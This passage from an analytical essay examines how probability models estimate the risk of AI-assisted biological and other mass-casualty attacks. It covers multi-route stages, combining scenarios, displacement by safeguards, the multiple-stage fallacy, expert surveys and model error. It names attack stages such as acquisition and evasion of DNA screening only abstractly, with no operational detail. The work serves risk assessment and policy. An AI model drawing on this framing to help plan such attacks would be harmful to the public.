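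P(stage) = 1 − (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₖ)

If the three stages of a chain have probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, their product is 0.3%. But the last two stages might each have three independent routes, with 0.1 being the chance of success on a single route. The chance that all three routes fail is then 0.9³, or about 73%, so each of those stages has a 27% chance of success. The probability for the whole chain rises to 0.3 × 0.271 × 0.271, or 2.2%, about seven times the original estimate.

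The formula assumes that attackers keep trying routes until one works. Someone with time or money for only one try still has a 10% chance at each stage, unless they can tell in advance which route will succeed. Bunn assumes a single try in his model of nuclear terrorism, so he averages the success rates of his four routes.

The formula also assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently. If the same lack of skill would defeat an attacker on all three routes, the extra routes don't raise the stage's probability. If no two routes ever succeed together, the stage's probability is the sum of theirs, or 30%. A stage's true probability must lie between that of its best route and the sum for all its routes, so the probability of the chain in the example could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.7% if the stages are independent of one another.

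The same people would attempt all the routes, so treating the routes as independent tends to exaggerate how much the extra routes add. But having the same people at every stage also links the stages, which raises the result. The table compares two invented populations with the same average chance of success, 10% per route. Everyone has a 30% chance of passing the first stage.

| Attackers' chance on each route | One route per stage | Three routes per stage | Increase |
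|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for everyone | 0.3% | 2.2% | 7-fold |
| 50% for one in five, zero for the rest | 1.5% | 4.6% | 3-fold |

In the second population, the extra routes add proportionally less, but the overall risk is twice as high because the capable fifth does well at both stages. An analyst who allowed for overlap between routes but multiplied the stages as if they were independent would get 0.9%, a fifth of the correct figure.

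Extra routes matter most where every route is hard. If the main route has a 70% chance of success, adding three independent routes at 10% each raises the stage's probability of success only to 78%. An estimate for a whole stage, such as Righetti's figure for operational success, may already include the alternatives, so adding an OR-gate to it could count some routes twice.

### A biological chain with OR-gates

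Anterola and colleagues' biological model has six stages: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. They treat acquisition and delivery as OR-gates because attackers could obtain material, or expose people to it, in more than one way. The other four stages are AND-gates. They conclude that using the probability of a single route for acquisition or delivery gives a lower bound on the attacker's chance of success, to the extent that one route can replace another.

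An attack can't be more likely to succeed than its hardest stage, but that stage may have more than one route through it. If it has three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 27%, so the limit for the whole attack is 27% rather than 10%. This weakens the common reassurance that a model that makes planning easy adds little risk while the physical stages remain hard. Anterola and colleagues also found no test that specifically measures AI's effect on delivery, so AI could make delivery easier without anyone noticing.

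Other features of their chain could make an estimate too low. DNA screening appears as a barrier at both acquisition and evasion, so an analyst might count it twice. The chain also requires attackers to enhance the agent, although the scenario for novices involves a known agent. Righetti treats enhancement as optional. If some attackers can skip a stage, the estimate should give that stage a probability of 1 for them.

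For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that others can test, which is whether a model ever completes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. They find the biological evidence too limited to set a numerical threshold, because the modern record contains effectively no successful sophisticated attacks to check an estimate against. They also find no biological test that covers the full chain, has been validated across companies, and is still hard enough to tell the best models apart.

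They therefore describe a possible future threshold. Experts would estimate AI's effect at each stage, and a Monte Carlo simulation would combine their estimates into a ratio of success with AI to success without it. An AI model would cross the threshold if the 90th percentile of that ratio exceeded a value set in advance, such as 2. At that value, a 10% chance that AI more than doubled attackers' success would put the model over the threshold.

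Under such a rule, a model could exceed the threshold because of uncertainty alone. For example, the 1.4-fold uplift per task in Active Site's laboratory trial has a 90th percentile of about 2.1 if the uncertainty is roughly log-normal. Anterola and colleagues guard against this by also requiring statistically significant uplift at acquisition, formulation and delivery, but nobody has yet produced the necessary estimates.

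Experts disagree about whether acquisition and delivery have enough interchangeable routes to count as OR-gates. The answer may depend on the attacker, since a state could pursue several routes at once while a novice might struggle to find one.

### Scenarios outside the chain

Even with OR-gates to add routes within a scenario, a model omits any scenario that the modeller never considered. Righetti's table of biological threats shows what his own model leaves out. It lists five kinds of actor (from non-experts to world-class teams), five classes of agent, and four ways to acquire one, which makes 100 combinations for deliberate releases alone. His model covers two of these, in which non-experts or highly skilled individuals make an epidemic virus themselves. Many of the other 98 are implausible or would kill few people, so the count is a poor measure of how much risk is missing.

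Organised groups are probably a more serious omission. Righetti quotes a 2024 assessment by Rose and colleagues that gives "somewhat capable" groups a 40 to 50% chance of success with a pandemic pathogen. Hadshar's database suggests that about one organisation every 22 years might have turned to epidemic agents. Suppose that each made a serious attempt, with a 45% chance in the laboratory, an invented 50% chance of operational success and Righetti's 20% chance of escalation. The yearly chance of an epidemic would be

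(1/22) × 0.45 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2%

This figure is slightly higher than the 0.17% from the hand calculation for lone wolves. It is probably too high, because most of those organisations never made a serious attempt, and Aum Shinrikyo failed with much simpler agents. But adding one missing scenario could plausibly double the estimate of today's risk.

The omission matters less for the risk that AI adds. A group that already has a 45% chance of succeeding in the laboratory can raise that chance by a factor of 2.2 at most. With the same number of attempts, AI help in the laboratory could therefore add no more than 0.25 percentage points a year to this scenario, compared with the roughly 1.2 points that Scenario A adds for lone wolves. This applies even more strongly to states, which often have the necessary skills already, so their intentions matter more than their access to AI.

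Agents that don't spread between people could also kill on a large scale. Righetti cites a 1993 estimate by the US Office of Technology Assessment that a single large attack on Washington, D.C. with such an agent could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Another omitted route is theft of an existing pathogen, which would bypass much of the laboratory work and the screening of DNA orders. Trials of laboratory uplift and measures of screening coverage would therefore reveal little about the risk of theft.

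The casualty threshold determines whether chemical attacks belong in the total. Righetti names chemical weapons as another way for people to misuse the same AI capabilities. Events like those in Kim and Potluri's data, which average 2,315 casualties, could easily exceed SB 53's threshold but would fall far short of Righetti's threshold of 10,000 deaths.

The case for including cyberattacks is weaker. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces a path from a capable AI model to the failure of critical infrastructure, but gives no probabilities or death tolls. Chin notes that people don't usually regard cyber risks as catastrophic, although one work the paper cites disagrees. The closest precedent in the paper is Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly disabled 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. It shows that malicious code can destroy equipment,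 but not that it can kill many people. Anterola and colleagues measure cyber harm only in dollars. A model of mass-casualty attacks could include a cyber scenario, but any probability assigned to it would be little more than a guess.

### Adding the scenarios together

To get a total, the modeller works out the expected number of successful attacks a year in each scenario and adds the results:

expected attacks a year = N₁P₁ + N₂P₂ + … + NₘPₘ

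N is the attempt rate in a scenario and P is the chance that one attempt succeeds. To estimate expected deaths, the modeller multiplies each term by the average deaths per successful attack before adding the terms. Adding the lone wolves' 0.17% to the illustrative 0.2% for organised groups gives 0.37% a year, or about one epidemic every 270 years, compared with one every 590 for lone wolves alone.

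Expected numbers of attacks can be added across scenarios even if the scenarios depend on one another. If a war made both groups and individuals more likely to attack, the expected total would still be the sum of the two expected numbers. But the chance of at least one attack depends on how the scenarios are related. If attacks cluster in bad years, that chance is lower than 1 − exp(−NP) for the same expected number of attacks.

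When scenarios are added together, each attack must appear in only one of them. Anterola and colleagues add up their cyber pathways but acknowledge that these overlap. Stolen passwords, for instance, may be the first stage of a ransomware attack on a large company. For a more mature model, they recommend an attack tree, a diagram that branches from the attacker's options to the possible final outcomes. The modeller then multiplies the harm of each final outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so that a password theft leading to ransomware counts once.

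The risk from one scenario can't exceed the total, so Righetti's estimate is a lower bound for biological risk if the figure for his one scenario is right. If his rates of attempts need the correction discussed earlier, the hand calculation falls from 0.17% to about 0.04%. If 0.04% is right, 0.17% is a lower bound on the total only if the missing scenarios add at least 0.13 percentage points.

The argument is also weaker for the risk that AI adds. That risk is the sum of the changes AI makes to the risk in each scenario, and some of those changes can be negative. If AI persuaded people who would have used bombs to try viruses instead, there would be more virus attempts and fewer bomb attempts. AI could also help defenders more than attackers in some scenarios. A single chain that shows a large increase can therefore overstate AI's net effect, even if everything in that chain is correct.

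### Scenarios nobody has written down

Outsiders can rarely check which scenarios AI developers have considered. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Only Meta and xAI described concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. xAI's five-step account of how AI could contribute to a biological or chemical weapon was the industry's most detailed. No developer published the probability or severity of its scenarios, and all 12 scored 10% or less on having a process for finding new kinds of risk.

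If a developer publishes only one pathway, its safeguards may look adequate because they block that pathway. Developers may consider other pathways internally, since Stelling and colleagues scored only public documents. At least one developer, Anthropic, has since rewritten its policy. Developers have good reasons not to publish a detailed list of ways to attack, but independent auditors could check a private list of scenarios.

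*Dark Speculation* offers a method for finding omitted attack routes. It sorts catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who judge future risks only by the historical record miss the last two groups. The paper calls this habit the Lucretius problem.

Its remedy is to write scenarios before assigning numbers. One team describes possible catastrophes in detail, including their causes and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters then give each scenario a probability and a range of losses. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats to add events that nobody had imagined before. The two teams work independently, which should make it harder for people to inflate the probability of scenarios they invented.

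Part of this process already exists. Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radiological car bomb at a specific street corner in Atlanta. That exercise assumed the attack would happen. Insurers know what they have insured near that corner, but they have no comparable data on how likely the attack is. *Dark Speculation* shows mathematically that its process can improve on estimates based only on observed events, under certain assumptions about costs. Nobody appears to have tested whether underwriters' probabilities for AI catastrophes would be accurate.

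More scenarios and routes also require more guesses. Giving acquisition and delivery three routes each would raise the number of probabilities in the biological model of Anterola and colleagues from 24 to 40, not counting estimates of how the routes depend on one another. An analyst can also raise the overall estimate by adding routes, just as a sceptic can lower it by adding steps. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a stage a 65% chance of success, and 20 give it an 88% chance.

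As a safeguard, the modeller can check how much a new branch would change the result. Adding a route with a 1% chance to a stage that already stands at 27% raises it only to 27.8%, so the modeller can leave it out. A new scenario needs its own chain if its expected harm could plausibly rival that of the scenarios already included. Organised groups meet that criterion, at least for estimates of today's total risk. Cyberattacks might meet it at a threshold of 50 deaths, but no source gives a basis for including them at 10,000.

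### Blocking one route

Displacement happens when a safeguard on one route sends attackers to another. In a single chain, closing the only route through a stage reduces the risk to zero. In the example with three routes at each of the last two stages, closing one of the six routes lowers the probability of passing its stage from 27% to 19%. The overall probability falls from 2.2% to 1.5%, a cut of only 30%. Halving the probability of the first stage, which has no alternative routes, would cut the overall risk by 50%.

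Closing the remaining routes through the same stage brings larger gains. The second closure lowers the overall chance from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the third lowers it to zero. A cost-benefit analysis that covered only the first closure would undervalue a programme that could close all three. In IFP's model of DNA screening, there is similarly little benefit until most suppliers take part.

These figures assume that attackers would have tried every route anyway. Suppose instead that each attacker tries only one route, with a third choosing each. If everyone who chose the closed route gives up, the stage's average success rate falls from 10% to 6.7%. If they all switch to another route, it stays at 10% and the safeguard achieves nothing. If half of them switch, it falls to 8.3%. The share who switch matters as much as the strength of the safeguard, but there is hardly any evidence on that share,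 and Aum Shinrikyo's switch to sarin is only one case.

Attackers can also switch to a different kind of weapon, and how much this matters depends on how deadly the alternatives are. Righetti points out that a terrorist who wants to kill more than 100 people could use conventional explosives or hijack an aircraft, but that killing around 300,000 is plausible only with a weapon of mass destruction. People who can no longer attempt an epidemic therefore have few other ways to kill as many people.

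In the hand calculation of Righetti's baseline, an average attempt has about a 0.07% chance of causing an epidemic. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is more than 1,500 expected deaths per attempt. Suppose a safeguard leads one of these attackers to use a bomb instead, with ten expected deaths and a 1% chance of killing more than 50 people (both figures are invented). The switch cuts expected deaths by more than 99%, but it makes an attack with more than 50 deaths about 14 times as likely, ignoring viral outbreaks too small to count as epidemics. The safeguard would therefore look harmful if it were judged only by the number of attacks above SB 53's threshold.

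## Whether splitting an event into steps distorts the estimate

People may judge an event's probability differently once an analyst has divided it into steps, even if the analysis leaves out no route to the event. In 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that an analyst can make almost any event look improbable by listing many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them. He called this the multiple-stage fallacy.

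| Probability given to each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 22% | 4.7% | 0.6% | 0.004% |

Many people would say "probably" for both a 60% and a 90% chance, but multiplying either figure across ten steps gives results that differ by a factor of nearly 60.

Yudkowsky argues, in part, that people multiply unconditional probabilities and forget alternative routes. He adds that people avoid extreme numbers, so they may give 60% to a step that is almost certain. A motivated sceptic, he says, will also be tempted to list more steps. He doubts that knowing about conditional probability is enough, because someone who only imagines that the first four steps have succeeded will change their view of the fifth less than someone who has watched them succeed.

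His main example, described in the wiki entry *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of whether Donald Trump would win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and therefore at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning, while Silver's figures implied 25%.

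This suggests that Silver's figures for the last two stages were too low, but it is much weaker evidence against his overall estimate. Replacing their combined 25% with 75% raises the product only from 1.6% to 4.7%, and a low figure may have been reasonable in advance, since the result surprised many people.

### Which way the bias runs

Avoiding extreme numbers lowers the product only if the true probabilities are high. If a step is very unlikely, avoiding extremes makes people overestimate it. For example, if an estimator moves every figure towards 50% by taking the square root of the odds, 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1), and 1% becomes about 9%.

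| Chain | True product | Estimated product |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 90% | 35% | 5.6% |
| Two steps at 90%, one at 1% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| Six steps at 90%, one at 1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

It would take about twelve steps at 90% to cancel the error in the single step at 1%.

Righetti's model is closer to the last two rows than to the first. It has few steps, and its result is small mainly because a few inputs are tiny, such as the 1% rate of laboratory success for STEM graduates. If his sources avoid extreme numbers, they will probably make the risk look too high. The survey answers that implied one serious attempt a year per 1,000 experts may be an example. Yudkowsky's criticism applies better to the argument that nuclear terrorists face 20 barriers, with a one-in-two chance of overcoming each.

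A modeller can test for the bias by asking one group to estimate a whole step and another to estimate its parts. If the first group gives operational success a 33% chance, for instance, the second would have to give each of four tasks about a 76% chance to match it. If they give each task 60% instead, the product is 13%, and the wording alone has cut the estimate by more than half. The test shows that the two answers are inconsistent, but not which is better.

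### What defenders of the method reply

Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman answered point by point on his blog in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He said he had made each probability conditional on success at all the earlier steps, and he knew of no alternative route with a significant chance. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, because he had wanted cryonics to work and, before building the model, had decided what probability would make him sign up.

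Kaufman accepted some of the criticism. He agreed that it is hard to reason as if imagined successes had happened, and thought people should therefore trust such estimates less. He also corrected his first version, which had included so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

In favor of the method, Kaufman argues that businesses use it all the time. To predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, they estimate the share who pass each stage and multiply. Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the final share directly, although he gives no data. The comparison is better evidence for the arithmetic than for attack models, because a business can observe thousands of visitors at every stage, while nobody has observed a complete attack of the kind Righetti models.

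The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a similar structure in a 2021 report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each conditional on the ones before, for a product of about 5%. The range shows that a careful estimator doesn't have to give every step a middling number. But Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, and small changes to the steps would be enough to justify that, since increasing each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value would double the product.

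Listing the premises at least lets a critic identify the one they dispute. Someone who would change the first of Carlsmith's 40% figures to 80%, but accepts the rest of his numbers, knows that their own estimate should be about 10%. Two people who had announced only 5% and 10% would first have to find out what they disagreed about.

### How people judge events as a whole

Experiments show that people also make mistakes when they judge an event whole instead of splitting it into steps. In 1973, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice between bets. One paid if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another paid if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning was 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

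Participants made the opposite mistake when any one success was enough. Most preferred the single draw, with a 50% chance of winning, to a bet with a 52% chance, which required drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. A person who judges an attack as a whole may therefore overestimate the chance of passing every stage and underestimate how much alternative routes raise the chance of success. Each bet's chance of winning differed from the single draw's by only two percentage points, so the experiment indicates the direction of the error but not how large it would be for an attack.

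A detailed story can make people overestimate the probability of a sequence of events. In a study that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations with the United States than a second group gave to a break in relations for any reason. The invasion scenario can't be more likely, because it is only one of the ways relations could break. A vivid account of one person's path to a bioweapon could mislead readers in the same way, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps helps correct the error.

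But splitting also causes errors. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams, called fault trees, of the reasons a car might not start. When a diagram left out major causes, people moved only part of the missing probability to "all other problems". Experienced mechanics did this too. They gave causes other than the battery, fuel system and engine a total of about 22% as a single category, but about 44% when the diagram listed them separately.

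This could bias attack models in either direction. A modeller who omits a route to success probably won't notice how much is missing, so the estimate will be too low. But a chain also lists ways for an attacker to fail, and naming ten of them may make failure seem more likely than naming three, even if the three include all the same possibilities. Naming more could correct an oversight, as it did for the mechanics, or exaggerate the difficulty. Experiments on cars and marbles can't show which would happen in estimates of terrorism risk.

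### Products and direct judgements compared

If splitting an event into steps greatly distorted the estimate, multiplying the steps should give a different result from judging the event directly. The eleven people who reviewed Righetti's draft gave overall judgements as well as their own ranges for each factor. Their median for the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% today to 0.6% if AI crossed his laboratory and operational thresholds.

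The reviewers estimated a sixfold increase, close to Righetti's sevenfold one, but this agreement is a weak test of the method. They had read his reasoning and had just estimated the steps themselves, so they were hardly judging the event as a whole. The agreement does show that informed readers didn't find his total absurd.

The survey by Williams and colleagues is a better test because its respondents hadn't seen Righetti's estimates. They forecast the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

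*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher estimate. It is based on a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study's 272 AI experts took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. For "weapons and cyberattacks", their average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 21% if governments and companies added no new safeguards, and 12% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These figures are equivalent to a constant risk of about 4.6% and 2.5% a year over five years.

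| Source | Method | What it counts | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Product of steps | Lone-wolf epidemics with over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% today, 1.0% with advanced AI |
| Righetti's reviewers | Overall judgement after reading the model | The same | 0.1% today, 0.6% with advanced AI |
| Williams and colleagues | Direct forecast | Human-caused epidemics with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% at baseline, 1.5% with advanced AI |
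| Saeri and colleagues | Direct forecast | Catastrophes from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 4.6%, or 2.5% with new safeguards |

Different definitions could easily explain the twofold gap between Righetti's 0.15% and the survey's 0.3%. The survey's higher casualty threshold should lower its figure only slightly. Righetti's range for deaths starts at 100,000, so on his numbers about 95% of the epidemics he counts would also pass the survey's threshold. The survey also covers accidents and every kind of attacker, which should raise its figure. Adding the illustrative 0.2% for organised groups to Righetti's estimate would close the gap.

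The Delphi study measures something much broader. Its definition of a catastrophe includes events that cause more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The category covers malware, autonomous weapons and biological weapons. Someone who expected a very expensive cyberattack but no mass deaths could therefore give a high probability. It would be a mistake to quote the 12% as the chance of an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack, or to omit that it assumes new safeguards.

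It also matters that Saeri and colleagues report means, while the other surveys report medians. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 20%, the median is 0.3% but the mean is 4.3%. The experts also rated only risks in their own areas, which they may worry about more than others do, and some had volunteered for the study. Because there is no separate figure for attacks that kill many people, nobody can tell how much of the gap would remain if the surveys used the same definition.

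These experts may also have given moderate probabilities to too many things. They judged 24 kinds of risk separately and gave each at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with new safeguards. If the risks were independent, this would imply at least a 71% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are likely to be correlated and the experts were never asked for a combined probability. Some of the categories also overlap. Still, someone could inflate the total this way by splitting the danger into many categories, just as a sceptic can shrink an estimate by splitting an attack into many steps.

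### When the capability changes a lot

Direct judgements and products of step probabilities diverge more in extreme cases. Williams and colleagues asked experts to estimate the yearly risk if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median estimate was 1.25%, about four times the baseline.

In the hand calculation of Righetti's model, raising STEM graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 50% increases the yearly chance from 0.17% to 2.1%. Doing the same for everyone else without a PhD brings it to about 8%. Both figures assume that nobody becomes more willing to attack. The product is higher than the direct judgement, whereas the multiple-stage fallacy would make it lower.

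The experts may have had good reasons for estimating a smaller increase. People who could make a virus only with AI's help would probably be worse at the later steps, and governments would probably react. But the experts may also have overlooked that a 50-fold change in one factor changes the product 50-fold if the other factors stay the same. The size of the gap depends on which survey answers one uses. Righetti compares his own AI scenario with a figure of about 2% from the same survey.

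The 1.5% is also inconsistent with a later result. Most of those surveyed expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. When Parry and colleagues later asked about a similar outbreak, the median was again 0.3%. The respondents and questions were different, and the later group may have doubted that a test score meant much. People may also overstate how far an imagined result would change their minds, the reverse of Yudkowsky's worry.

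Direct judgements also vary widely, which a single median doesn't show. In the later survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold range. The fifteen people who had best predicted the laboratory trial had a median estimate of 0.18%, which fell to 0.10% after they saw the results. That is some reason to prefer the lower estimates, although accurate predictions about novices in a laboratory don't guarantee accurate predictions about terrorists.

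### Whether to ask experts directly

In 2026, a critic of nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks argued in a public exchange with the researchers who built them that they should simply ask experts to estimate the yearly damage directly. He said experts who know what a new AI model can do will consider things that a fixed chain of steps omits. For example, attackers may try far more often if attacks become profitable, and defenders may spend more if losses grow. He was also unimpressed that experts agreed more easily on narrow questions. He argued that if they agree about the steps but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and that using a model chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement.

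The modellers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that broad ones lead people to imagine different scenarios without realising it. They cited older research that favours splitting. They also wanted to know which factors drive the risk, which they couldn't learn from a single number. But they accepted that multiplying the answers might lose any accuracy gained from the narrow questions. They had not compared the two methods and hoped to use both in future.

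The critic's point about omitted considerations is strong for cyberattacks, which are frequent and quickly provoke a response. Experts have no comparable experience of epidemic terrorism to help them judge its overall probability, but they do know something about laboratory work, arrests and DNA orders. Researchers can't score a forecast of a 0.3% yearly risk after one year without an attack, but they can test answers about some of the steps. Active Site's trial, for example, showed that most forecasters had overestimated AI's help.

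How finely to split an event remains a matter of judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 specialists at which participants warned that extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy when data are poor. More factors also mean more relationships to estimate. Going from five factors to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from 10 to 45.

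Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing several models with different structures instead of searching for a single best one. If two models give different totals but the same ranking of two safeguards, a policymaker can still use the ranking. If the rankings also differ, the assumptions to investigate are those that differ between the models. A direct forecast could serve as one of the models if the forecasters write it down before they see the product of the step probabilities.

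### The chance that the model itself is wrong

A credible interval covers uncertainty about a model's inputs, but the model may also be wrong in ways its author hasn't considered. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk given that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

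P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

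The effect is smaller for attack models, whose estimates are less extreme, but it can still matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model's estimate of 0.15% is wrong and that the risk is really 2%. The combined estimate is

0.9 × 0.15% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.34%

This is more than twice the original, and about 60% of it comes from the case in which the model is wrong.

A flawed model can also overstate the risk. Ord and colleagues reply that this hardly matters when the calculated probability is extremely low, because almost any alternative will be higher. An estimate of 0.15% has further to fall, but allowing for model error can still raise it much more than lower it. If the risk were zero whenever the model was wrong, a 10% chance of error would lower the estimate only to 0.135%.

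A 10% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Many of these errors are harmless, but Bunn's policy example and Righetti's rate of assassination plots contain larger ones. Correcting Righetti's figure would probably lower his estimate, so a mistake doesn't always mean the danger was underestimated.

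Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is sound by multiplying the probabilities that the background theory is adequate, that the model applies it adequately, and that the calculations are correct. This is also conjunctive decomposition, and it has the same weakness. An analyst who gives each of the three 90% will conclude that the argument has a 27% chance of being flawed, and with the same 2% as before, the estimate rises to 0.65%. If 97% is a fairer figure for each, the chance of a flaw is about 9% and the estimate is 0.31%.

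A second argument helps if it could fail only for different reasons than the first. Suppose that two independent methods both gave 0.15%, and each had a 10% chance of being flawed. The chance that both were flawed would be 1%. If the risk in that case were 2%, the combined estimate would be about 0.17%. Righetti's model and the expert surveys are less independent than this because they share some of their evidence. If the chance that both were flawed were 5% instead, the estimate would be about 0.24%.
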